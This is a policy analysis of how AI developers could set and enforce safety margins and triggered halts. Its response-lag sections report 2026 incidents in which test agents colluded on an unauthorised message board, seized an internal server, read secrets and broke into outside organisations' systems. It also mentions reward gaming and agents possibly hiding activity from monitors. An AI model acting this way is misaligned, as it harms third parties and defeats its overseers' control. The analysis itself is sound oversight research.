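A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can retest, restrict or withdraw the model when a new enhancement appears. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers monitor what customers send and receive, so they can block a risky enhancement while people are developing it. They think good monitoring might allow a smaller margin. Monitoring would work less well against a system like Land's, since each company sees only its own share of the requests.

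A developer can't withdraw a model's weights once it has published them. Anybody can copy the model, fine-tune it, and apply techniques that researchers publish years later. Its margin therefore has to last for as long as people keep using and improving it, rather than only until the next test, as with a closed model. A trigger can stop the release only if it goes off before the developer publishes the weights. After that, a halt can only prevent the release of more dangerous models.

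How long a margin lasts depends on how fast enhancements accumulate. If new techniques were worth a doubling of training computation every year, a sixfold margin would last about two years and seven months. If they were worth a tenfold increase every year, it would last about nine months. These rates are only illustrations. Eli and Joel tried to forecast the real one in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* in March 2024, but warned that their work contained much guesswork. Davidson and colleagues couldn't say whether a given model's improvement eventually reaches a ceiling. If it does, a large enough margin might make a release permanently safe. Otherwise, any margin eventually runs out.

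Stolen weights also cannot be recalled, and the stolen model may be more capable than any published one. METR gave theft as one reason for having a margin. Fewer people can improve a stolen model than a published one, but the thief can use all the published techniques, and many criminal groups could afford a fine-tuning run, which costs $5,000 to $500,000. The developer may not know about the theft, and could halt its own work at the right moment while someone else continued with a copy.

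Skill still limits what a thief could do. In principle, an AI agent might supply some of that skill by choosing the data and running the fine-tuning. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tested agents on this work and found that letting them use more tokens helped with easier goals, such as improving a model's results on primary-school mathematics. On a difficult mathematics competition, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more solved problem, which could have been chance. The agents kept refining their first plan even when they needed a better one. With agents like these, a thief would probably still need capable engineers to make a model much better at something hard.

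### What continues when training stops

A company could keep a promise to stop training and still have a more dangerous model six months later. Suppose it cancels its next main training run when its current model is a sixfold margin below the danger level, but its engineers continue with reinforcement learning, scaffolding and research into new methods. If they find an improvement as large as Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning training, the existing model passes the danger level.

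Companies already get much of their progress this way. According to a September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. A rule against any training run larger than the previous one would have allowed GPT-5.

A halt meant to stop an ability from improving has to cover post-training aimed at that ability and the research behind that training. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* supports pausing algorithmic and run-time improvements as well as large training runs. It says a pause on those improvements would be harder to enforce, because governments can trace hardware more easily than software. Within a company, managers can tell staff to stop, but safety researchers also need to fine-tune models and build scaffolding,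 and some of what they learn would make the models more capable.

Research also lowers the computation that developers need for new models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixtyfold a year, or by half every two months. The estimate depends partly on weights its author chose by judgement. If it is right, a sixfold margin would delay other developers by only about five months, compared with about 21 months at the eight-month halving time Carlsmith cites.

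This rate applies to new models trained to reach a level that another model has already reached, so it doesn't measure how fast a finished model improves. A halt on all training would prevent developers from using these efficiency gains, but a halt on large runs alone would still let smaller developers catch up. They may do so partly by learning from the leading models. Davidson and colleagues describe a small model that gained the equivalent of about ten times its training computation by learning from the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That method can't improve the strongest model, which has no stronger model to learn from, so a halt at the frontier would limit how much any developer could gain from it.

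Limits on computation would slow some research too. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* distinguishes discoveries that depend on large amounts of computation from those that don't. Layer normalization, a technique that makes training faster, helped with the much smaller networks of 2016 and is still used. Researchers could keep finding improvements like this on modest hardware during a halt. If most of the important discoveries need large amounts of computation, restricting chips would slow progress in methods as well as in model size.

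### Triggers based on training computation

Post-training enhancements are a particular problem for rules triggered by the size of a training run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A 2023 US executive order set a similar threshold at 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025. Crossing either threshold brought duties such as testing or reporting rather than a halt, but a halt with the same trigger would have the same weakness.

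*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that these rules assume developers make models more capable mainly by enlarging the main training run. If a company lets a model reason for longer each time someone uses it, the extra computation happens after training. Counting it would require a very broad reading of the Act's phrase about computation used for training. The Act also regulates "models", but the danger may come from systems built around them. Such a threshold would count none of the computation used by Land's system, because he trained no model.

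A fixed threshold also becomes less strict as methods improve. At the eight-month halving time, a model that takes 10²⁵ calculations to train today would take about 3.5 × 10²⁴ a year later. At MIRI's estimate, it would take fewer than 2 × 10²³, one-fiftieth of the European threshold. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would have to examine many more models, most of them harmless.

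When Caputo wrote, several companies were reportedly disappointed with their largest training runs, though he acknowledged disagreement about whether scaling up training had reached its limits. His criticism applies even if larger runs still produce better models, because a trigger that counts only training computation misses every gain from other sources.

The European law partly protects against this, because the Commission can also designate a model for its abilities, however much computation its training took. Caputo doubts that this will work well in practice, because officials with limited staff need a simple way to decide which models to examine, and the computation threshold gives them one. The threshold can still identify the largest developers' models reasonably well. To catch the rest, he proposes that governments require more transparency and also monitor data, computation at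 run time and new algorithms. PauseAI's proposal also includes a condition based on ability. It would pause general models that take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, that have more than a trillion parameters, or that developers expect to exceed GPT-4. But PauseAI concedes that nobody can easily predict a model's abilities before training it.

### Whether retesting solves the problem

Defenders of triggers can reply that a company needn't predict every enhancement to a closed model, because it can retest the model after a set amount of improvement and withdraw it if the new result is too high. The margin then has to cover only the improvement between two tests.

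METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how testers might plan for improvement after an assessment. METR used the growth of earlier OpenAI models and a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the uncertainty to project how far the time horizons of OpenAI's models could rise by April 2026. It projected a rise from this model's 2 hours 42 minutes to at most 13 hours 25 minutes. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either catastrophic risk it was considering, runaway automation of AI research or models that survive independently of humans. It therefore saw little risk from about six more months of ordinary development.

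The projected horizon was five times the measured one, which suggests roughly how much margin for improvement would be needed if tests were six months apart. But the projection assumed no break in the trend. METR said an algorithmic breakthrough could invalidate the projection, and that it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months. The projection also relied on OpenAI's assurance that the company had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.

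Retesting works best when the developer makes the enhancement itself. If OpenAI invents a new kind of reasoning training, it can test the resulting model before giving it to staff or customers. A large gain is then less dangerous, because testers examine the new version before it is widely used. A company that makes many small changes can add them up and retest when the total is large enough.

Adding up these improvements is difficult, however. The same set of tools gave no gain in translation and a gain of more than 20 on factual questions, so a company that measured its progress on one task could badly misjudge its progress on another. Effective compute has the same problem, because nobody knows how much an improved method helps with a particular ability until someone has tested it. A company could run a short set of dangerous-capability tests after every substantial change, and the full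 set when the short one shows a rise in capability.

A rule triggered by a set amount of improvement works poorly for enhancements made outside the company, because the developer doesn't know how much improvement has taken place. It would have learned about Land's system from a public leaderboard, but an attacker wouldn't submit results to one. Regular retests with the best public scaffolding would catch published methods, and rewards for outsiders who report worrying enhancements might catch some others. Methods that people keep to themselves would still go undetected, so even a closed model needs a margin for enhancements its developer has never seen.

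## How long it takes to notice a danger and stop

Retesting helps only if people act on the results. After a test or an accident shows that a model can do something dangerous, people have to believe it, someone with authority has to order a stop, and engineers have to find everything that is still running. Few sources give the dates needed to measure how long this takes, but OpenAI and Anthropic both published timelines after each discovered, in the summer of 2026, that its models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

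### From a saved model to a complete stop

The path from ability to halt has seven stages:

1. The ability exists in a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training.
2. Staff or automated systems inside the company start using the model.
3. Testers run a test that could reveal the ability.
4. Somebody works out what the result means.
5. Somebody with authority decides to stop.
6. Engineers shut down training and other runs, and cut off access to the weights.
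7. The company tells other developers and governments, which may then have to act themselves.

The response lag begins with the first evidence of danger, which is usually a test result, though an odd entry in a security log can come earlier. The rules determine whether staff may use a model before anyone tests it, but most rules concern release to the public.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several countries' requirements. In China, companies that offer generative AI to the public must pass a security assessment before release. In the European Union, developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code, they must have a safety framework before they put a model on the market and run lighter tests at trigger points, which can depend on training computation,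 the stage of development or who has access. A developer that sets its first trigger point late can therefore let its staff use a model before any such test.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that internal use of AI models often comes before release and involves the most capable versions, yet is among the least regulated uses. Formal rules mostly don't cover tools that a company never intends to sell.

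OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at the company, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have applied to it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, dates the start of the model's training to 11 June. By 26 June, agents running on the model were taking part in a hacking test, and the delays came after this early testing.

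### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other shared an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

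OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had received several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal server, responders discovered that the agents had also taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

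Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI linked the attack to the agents only on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among their files.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff see unauthorised internet access, about 26 May | Responders begin shutting down the hacking test, 19 July | about 54 days |
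| Alert traced to the hacking test, 27 June | Same shutdown, 19 July | 22 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face begins, 11 July | Same shutdown, 19 July | 8 days |
| Attack begins, 11 July | OpenAI links it to its own agents, 20 July | 9 days |
| New alert, 19 July, 12:03 | Shutdown begins, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| New alert, 19 July | OpenAI stops training and using the research model, 25 July | 6 days |
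| OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | It announces a wider training pause, 18 August | 29 days |
| OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | It restarts its largest training run, 28 August | 39 days |
| Anthropic's earliest break-in, April | Anthropic stops its hacking tests, 23 July | 12 to 16 weeks |
| OpenAI discloses its incident, 21 July | Anthropic stops its hacking tests, 23 July | 2 days |
| Anthropic has identified all three of its incidents, 24 July | It notifies the organisations affected, 27 July | 3 days |
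| Anthropic stops its hacking tests, 23 July | It publishes its account, 30 July | 7 days |

Most of OpenAI's delay came after someone had noticed a problem. According to its report, a team elsewhere in the company saw the message board in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, who could have ordered a stop, still didn't know about it or understand why it mattered. Responders who investigated the 27 June alert identified the right test but let it continue.

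The time taken to stop also depends on what counts as stopping. After the last alert, it took under six hours to begin ending the first runs, six days to stop the main model's training and ten days to shut down the last known checkpoint. Responders began ending runs of the hacking test on 19 July. Between the alert and then, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring. By 23 July, teams reported that they had shut down all work with that family of research models and secured the weights. On 29 July, they found another checkpoint from the family and shut that down too.

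The start of the wider training pause is harder to date. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, but gave no starting date. If the two weeks were over by then, as the wording suggests, the pause began by 4 August, at most 15 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. The 29 days in the table therefore measure the time until the public announcement, and the pause itself began sooner.

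OpenAI also said that, immediately after the incident, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that this run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

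All these response times come only from OpenAI. METR examined what the agents did up to 13 July, but its review did not cover OpenAI's investigation or planned fixes. OpenAI had an interest in looking quick, though it reported the warnings it missed and conceded that some could have prompted an earlier response.

The attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days when OpenAI began its shutdown. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack itself, two days after detecting it. METR found that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but couldn't establish why. According to Willison, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from their first foothold to full control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers. If a model can act this fast by itself, a company that stops it within a day of the first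 alert may still be too late.

### The breaches that Anthropic found by looking

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Anthropic's models got into real organisations' systems from a testing partner's environment. Anthropic and the partner had believed the environment was sealed, but it had a live internet connection. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic learned of them only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check its own records.

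Staff began the review on 23 July, found suspicious transcripts and stopped all hacking tests the same day. They had identified all three incidents by the next day. The review covered 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved in the incidents. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

Anthropic took at least 12 weeks to find its first evidence and less than a day to act on it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Such a sample would rarely include a problem that appears in six of 141,006 runs.

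The company reacted faster where it was already monitoring. In February, staff saw that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards during training. They discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, so they must have noticed within about three days of the behaviour taking hold. In April, the company froze all changes to its training environments for roughly a month because new environments were arriving faster than staff could check them.

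Close monitoring doesn't guarantee a quick response. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake on 27 June.

### Why a capability trigger might be faster or slower

In both cases, the companies were responding to something their models had done. Under a capability trigger, they would be responding to a test score, which could take much more or much less time.

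A company would probably take longer to interpret a score and decide to stop than the incidents suggest. Once Hugging Face confirmed that the stolen credentials matched, nobody at OpenAI could seriously dispute that the attack had happened. A score is much easier to dispute. For example, METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon fell on both sides of 40 hours. A company that had promised to stop at 40 hours could spend weeks discussing which estimate was right, and no victim would be pressing it for an answer.

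A danger that shows up in a scheduled test would probably be noticed sooner, because the testers are waiting for the result. Anthropic's 12 to 16 weeks are therefore a poor guide to how long a high score would go unread, though they may be a good guide to how long it takes to notice a danger that nobody is testing for. Anthropic later admitted that its audits before release had not revealed that its models were this severely misaligned. The published cases also include only dangers that somebody eventually discovered, so typical noticing times may be longer.

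OpenAI was also partly improvising. Its report says that this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents, so it wasn't clear which team should take charge. A company with a published trigger has at least written down what should happen next, so it might act faster than OpenAI did. But the model OpenAI shut down was a research prototype that few employees used. Managers would probably hesitate longer before withdrawing a product with paying customers, because that would cost much more.

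The 60 days from the first sighting in May to the end of the research model's training are long enough to matter, but not very long relative to the pace of progress. AISI estimates that hacking time horizons double every 4.7 months, which implies growth of about a third over 60 days. If a stop has to wait two years for an international agreement, the same trend gives about five doublings, or more than a thirtyfold increase. Even a slow company would stop much sooner than that, which matters for Grace's argument that nobody can plan to stop at exactly the right moment.

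### Stopping several developers at once

If one company stops and its competitors carry on, they may soon reach the same ability. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme for this in 2023, with five steps:

1. Developers or outside organisations test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. When a model proves dangerous enough, its developer pauses all training of that model. It also pauses the development and release of similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and stops publishing related research.
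3. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own work on similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, finds out why it did what it did in the tests, and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the first, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree in advance to pause together. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and promise to stop if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% thought that leading developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities.

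The developer can pass on the news quickly by emailing its competitors or publishing the result, and a shared auditor can notify all its clients at once. Other developers could then take much longer to decide which of their own models are "similar". Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing architecture, size, training data or computation, but don't specify how alike two models must be. A company with an important release coming up would have good reason to argue that its model is different.

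The events of July offer a rough test of voluntary halts. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, and Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests two days later. That was fast, but Anthropic stopped because it had found suspicious transcripts of its own, so this is not evidence that a company would stop only because a competitor's model had proved dangerous.

Competition law is a further obstacle. Rivals who agree to limit what they produce may be breaking the law, even if their reasons are good, and a joint promise to stop developing AI models could look like such an agreement. Alaga and Schuett consider this one of the main problems and think sending notices through a third party could avoid some of it. Developers would need to settle the legal question well before a model failed a test, because consulting lawyers only afterwards would add to the delay.

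Developers would also want proof that the others had stopped. By default, the scheme depends on goodwill. Companies could set up channels for whistleblowers, or give an auditor or regulator the right to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings. Binding contracts would let developers sue a company that broke its promise. But checking is difficult even for a company's own staff. Six days after its teams had reported the whole model family shut down, OpenAI found a checkpoint it had missed, and an outside inspector would know less about where to look.

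The length of a pause matters too. OpenAI restarted its largest run 39 days after linking its agents to Hugging Face. If rivals had to wait that long whenever anyone's model failed a test, they would have a strong motive to dispute the result or leave the scheme.

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing development across the industry. Three years earlier, Alaga and Schuett were already worried about the first two requirements, legality and verifiability.

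### What governments can order

A regulator could settle some of these disputes by ordering every developer to stop. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Article 93 lets it ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before the Commission does so, its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company.

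The Commission has to hear about the problem first. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Code of Practice requires companies to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and serious cybersecurity breaches within five. Officials then need time to assess the report and talk to the company, so a recall within a few weeks seems more realistic than one within a few days. This is a guess based on the procedure, since the Act's powers are so new.

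Withdrawing models from the market would also do little about a research prototype such as OpenAI's, which was never on the market. A regulator would need power over training and internal use, the areas where Mehta finds formal rules weakest.

American law concentrates on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. At the federal level, Mehta identifies two offices in the Commerce Department that could receive incident reports, but neither has a mandate to require or enforce AI incident reporting by companies. OpenAI voluntarily informed the White House when it decided to delay Astra because of the model's possible hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows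 release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Reporting deadlines can only shorten the last stage. A company can't report an incident before it knows about it, so a 24-hour rule would not have shortened the weeks in which Anthropic's breaches went unnoticed. The deadlines described here also apply to incidents, so they might not cover a worrying test score.

China's regulators have more control before release, because they can refuse to register a public service that fails its assessment. Zhang and colleagues point out that these assessments mostly concern content and ordinary security, and recommend adding tests for catastrophic abilities. The country's emergency law already divides disaster management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. A technical committee has adapted these phases for generative AI, with four levels of severity. Officials therefore have a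 procedure to follow, though the guidance covers accidents and attacks in more detail than stopping a training run.

### How much preparation could help

Defenders of triggers can reply that much of this delay was avoidable. OpenAI has since set much shorter targets. Its monitoring system checks models' reasoning and actions, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

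The second half hour would change more than the first. On 27 June, responders had a real alert and knew which test had caused it, but they let the test continue because they didn't think they had a reason to stop it. The new rule would require them to pause unless they had a reason to continue. If it had covered that alert and they had followed it, they would have paused the test two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

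OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI was judging its own system and already knew what to look for. Agents might also learn to hide their activity better. In individual test runs, Anthropic now uses a classifier to block an attempted escape before the model can carry it out, end the task and alert a human. The first stop therefore no longer depends on a person responding to an alert.

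OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computation as running it. Monitoring systems will also interrupt harmless work, and people who see many false alarms may start dismissing real ones, as Anthropic's reviewers did.

A company could apply the same default to capability scores. Once a model reached the trigger, work would stop after a fixed number of days unless testers could show that the result was wrong. Anthropic's 2023 policy already called for pausing before doing the analysis, unless the required security was in place. A deadline would limit how long people could argue over METR's three figures, though managers could still overrule it.

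Companies can also make it easier to stop. Alaga and Schuett, drawing on earlier work, suggest that developers allow for possible pauses in their research plans, line up other projects for computers that a pause would leave idle, and avoid promising release dates. A manager who has done this has fewer reasons to hope that an alarming result is a mistake.

Evidence from practice runs is still missing. Mehta outlines exercises in which one team attacks and another defends, but leaves the details for a future pilot. In a much simpler but still useful drill, a developer could pick a model, announce that it has reached the trigger, and time how long staff take to find and stop every copy. With such a drill, OpenAI might have discovered before July that its responders lacked a quick way to halt every run of a particular test. It is now building tools to do that.

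## Safety margins and graded thresholds

Drills and better monitoring can shorten the response lag, but no company can stop at the exact moment a model becomes dangerous. Defenders of triggered halts therefore set the trigger below the danger level, so that a model can improve for a while after the alarm without becoming dangerous. They also set a series of rising thresholds, so that a developer whose model reaches one has to prepare for the next. Whether this leaves enough time depends on how far the trigger is below the danger level and how fast models improve.

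### Setting off the alarm early

One way to place a trigger early is to test for an easier ability than the one people fear. In the discussion under *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a participant said they had recommended self-replication as a test because a model can probably learn to copy itself to other computers before it can do almost anything catastrophic, such as designing superhuman weapons or organising a coup. But they added that once a model can copy itself, there is a meaningful chance of catastrophe unless the developer has much more thorough tests.

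Testers can also look for the dangerous ability itself, using easier tasks. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, starts with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Testers then design cheaper tests that any model capable of passing the limit eval would also pass, so a model that fails one of these would probably fail the limit eval too. The margin is the difference in difficulty between the cheaper test and the real danger, and it shrinks each time models pass a test and testers move to a harder one. If a model passes the limit eval, no harder test is practical, and Karnofsky would assume that the model may well be dangerous.

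His tripwires are closer to danger levels than to triggers. He proposes six:

- advising an amateur on a chemical or biological weapon;
- raising a modest state weapons programme to the standard of top experts;
- making professional persuasion far cheaper for its effect;
- raising a modest state hacking programme to the standard of the best intelligence services;
- finding valuable software flaws much faster;
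- automating AI research.

To qualify as a tripwire, an ability must create a plausible threat that could emerge fairly soon and that only difficult safeguards would contain. It must also carry a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of causing more than $100 billion. Karnofsky presents the list of tripwires as a sketch, and thinks the case for the two hacking tripwires is probably weaker than the case for some of the others.

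He also wants each description to be definite enough to design a test around. The companies' early wording was often too vague for that. Google DeepMind's first framework referred to "significantly enabling a non-expert" to develop known biological threats, and OpenAI's to "meaningfully improved assistance". Two competent testers could disagree about whether a model had reached either level, so nobody can measure a margin below it.

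A third way is to lower the pass mark. The commenter who had helped draft the testing method for Anthropic's first policy listed the details they considered important: a model passes a task if it succeeds 10% of the time, and testers spend about $1,000 on computing per task, build good scaffolding, and fine-tune the model on similar practice tasks.

The low pass mark makes the trigger fire at a lower level of capability, because a model that succeeds one time in ten usually needs more development before it succeeds reliably. The other details reduce the elicitation gap. The budget, for example, was about 100 times the average cost of a 50-million-token run on AISI's hacking tasks. But testing against a 10% pass mark requires many attempts. A model that succeeds exactly 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row, and testers need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing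 at least one success.

### Intervals and levels in the first policies

In 2023, Anthropic combined its sixfold margin with tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. OpenAI's first framework called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first framework aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It relied on early-warning tests, which a model should set off before it reaches the critical capability level. A sixfold increase between tests could use up a margin as large as Anthropic's.

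A year later, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its own rules. It had finished its latest tests three days late because staff wanted more time for elicitation. Even so, some tests still left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The company concluded that three months was too short for good tests and extended the interval to six.

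That decision allows careful testing, which reduces the elicitation gap, but it also means models improve for longer between tests. Whether the change made a late halt more or less likely depends on which effect was larger, and Anthropic gave no figures for either.

The review also showed that the sixfold margin was more a target than a measurement. For one risk area, Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to establish the margin, because no available technique could predict one with confidence. Staff relied instead on rough predictions and observations of earlier models. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk as long as abilities grew fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

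Graded thresholds were meant to make up for some of this uncertainty. Anthropic's policy had numbered AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. Before scaling past the third level, the company had to define the fourth, publish tests for it and get the board's approval. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for automated AI research into two, the first for a model that could do a junior researcher's work and a later one for a model that dramatically accelerated progress. It also promised to reconsider its thresholds every time it moved up to a new set of safeguards. OpenAI's top two levels were High and Critical.

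A ladder gives useful notice only if its levels are far enough apart. If the security for the next level takes 18 months to build and abilities double every four months, the lower level has to be 4.5 doublings below the upper one, a factor of about 23. If the levels are closer than that, the developer will reach the upper one unprepared and have to halt. The main purpose of a ladder is to let developers avoid halting by starting to build early.

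Critics have objected that whoever trains the first model at each level will do so with the safeguards of the level below. That matters little if the model has crossed only the trigger, but it makes it hard to decide whether to start a large training run. If researchers think there is a 10% chance that the next fourfold increase will take a model past the trigger, the early policies did not make clear whether they should prepare first. The reply was that more sensitive tests can make the chance of missing a dangerous model almost arbitrarily small. This is true for an ability that grows gradually, but more sensitive tests also trigger earlier.

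### What is in force now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, in effect since 8 July 2026, has no sixfold margin. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low, but doesn't say what evidence they should use.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as they were up to 30 days earlier. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. This second 30-day period starts at the decision, so staff may already have been using the model for some time.

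The thresholds are still roughly graded. The lowest threshold covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The next covers models that could help a well-funded team develop a new weapon, if the team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model passes the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It also passes if AI is plausibly a substantial cause of a doubling in the pace of progress and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic adds that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible.

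A forecast can set off this last trigger, because Anthropic counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. The trigger could therefore fire a full assessment interval sooner. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US regulators in November 2026 that it had met the threshold based on expected future models.

Meeting the threshold doesn't automatically lead to a halt, though, because Anthropic's promise to delay now depends partly on its competitors. If Anthropic has a model that meets the threshold, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In other situations, it says it "would strongly consider" pausing. So a trigger could fire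 with plenty of safety margin left, and Anthropic could continue development without breaking its policy.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the February version a plan of action and not a set of commitments, since it rests on arguments that the company judges for itself and can be changed at any time. This is slightly too harsh, because the conditional promise to delay is a commitment, and breaking it would be embarrassing. But a halt that depends on the company's view of its own lead is much harder for outsiders to predict than one that depends on a test.

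### Early signs of automated research

*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025), a research note that Davidson calls rough, sets the danger level for automated research at AI that makes a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Software progress means better algorithms, data, prompts and scaffolding, without additional computing power. At that speed, if the computation needed to train a given model used to halve every year, it would halve every four months.

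Davidson proposes a pause at the first of two warning signs, unless strong safeguards are already in place. The first is that a company makes three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI. He chose the long period so that a lucky breakthrough wouldn't trigger a pause, and he wants companies to measure their progress every two months. If AI is very likely the cause, a year's progress in six months is enough.

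The amount of warning depends on the period over which the pace is measured. Suppose the pace rises steadily from normal to three times normal over 18 months. The average over those months is twice normal, so the 18-month sign appears just as the pace reaches Davidson's danger level, leaving no time to act. The six-month sign appears after a year, when the pace is about 2.3 times normal, and leaves six months to act. A company that waits for the longer record to be confident that AI is responsible could lose all of its warning.

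Davidson's second sign is meant to catch sudden acceleration, which the first would miss. Testers give the model perhaps ten AI research tasks, chosen so that a model that can't do half of them almost certainly couldn't triple the pace of progress. When models get close to passing, testers write harder tasks that meet the same condition.

If a model passes the test but the company doubts that it would speed up research much, Davidson suggests pausing and giving a few employees access. A randomised trial would compare their productivity with and without the model. If the company decides to carry on, it would reconsider every month for six months and choose a new test that would make it pause again. This procedure is more careful than most published policies, but it also means that a low trigger creates a lot of work once a model reaches it.

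Measurement is the weak point. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, but that the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR used a different baseline and measure from Davidson's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But if estimates on Davidson's scale were as uncertain, a company couldn't tell whether it was well below the trigger or already at the danger level.

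### How large the margin has to be

Everything that uses up a margin can go into one condition:

M > g(D + L) + E + P + J

M is the safety margin, and g is the growth in ability per month. D is the assessment interval and L is the response lag, both in months. E is the elicitation gap. P is the ability the model gains after work stops, for example when a thief fine-tunes stolen weights. J is any jump in ability beyond the growth included in g. M, E, P and J are measured in doublings of ability, so a margin of three doublings means a factor of eight.

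The assessment interval counts in full because a model might pass the trigger the day after a test. The terms add up because each doubling, whatever its cause, multiplies the ability.

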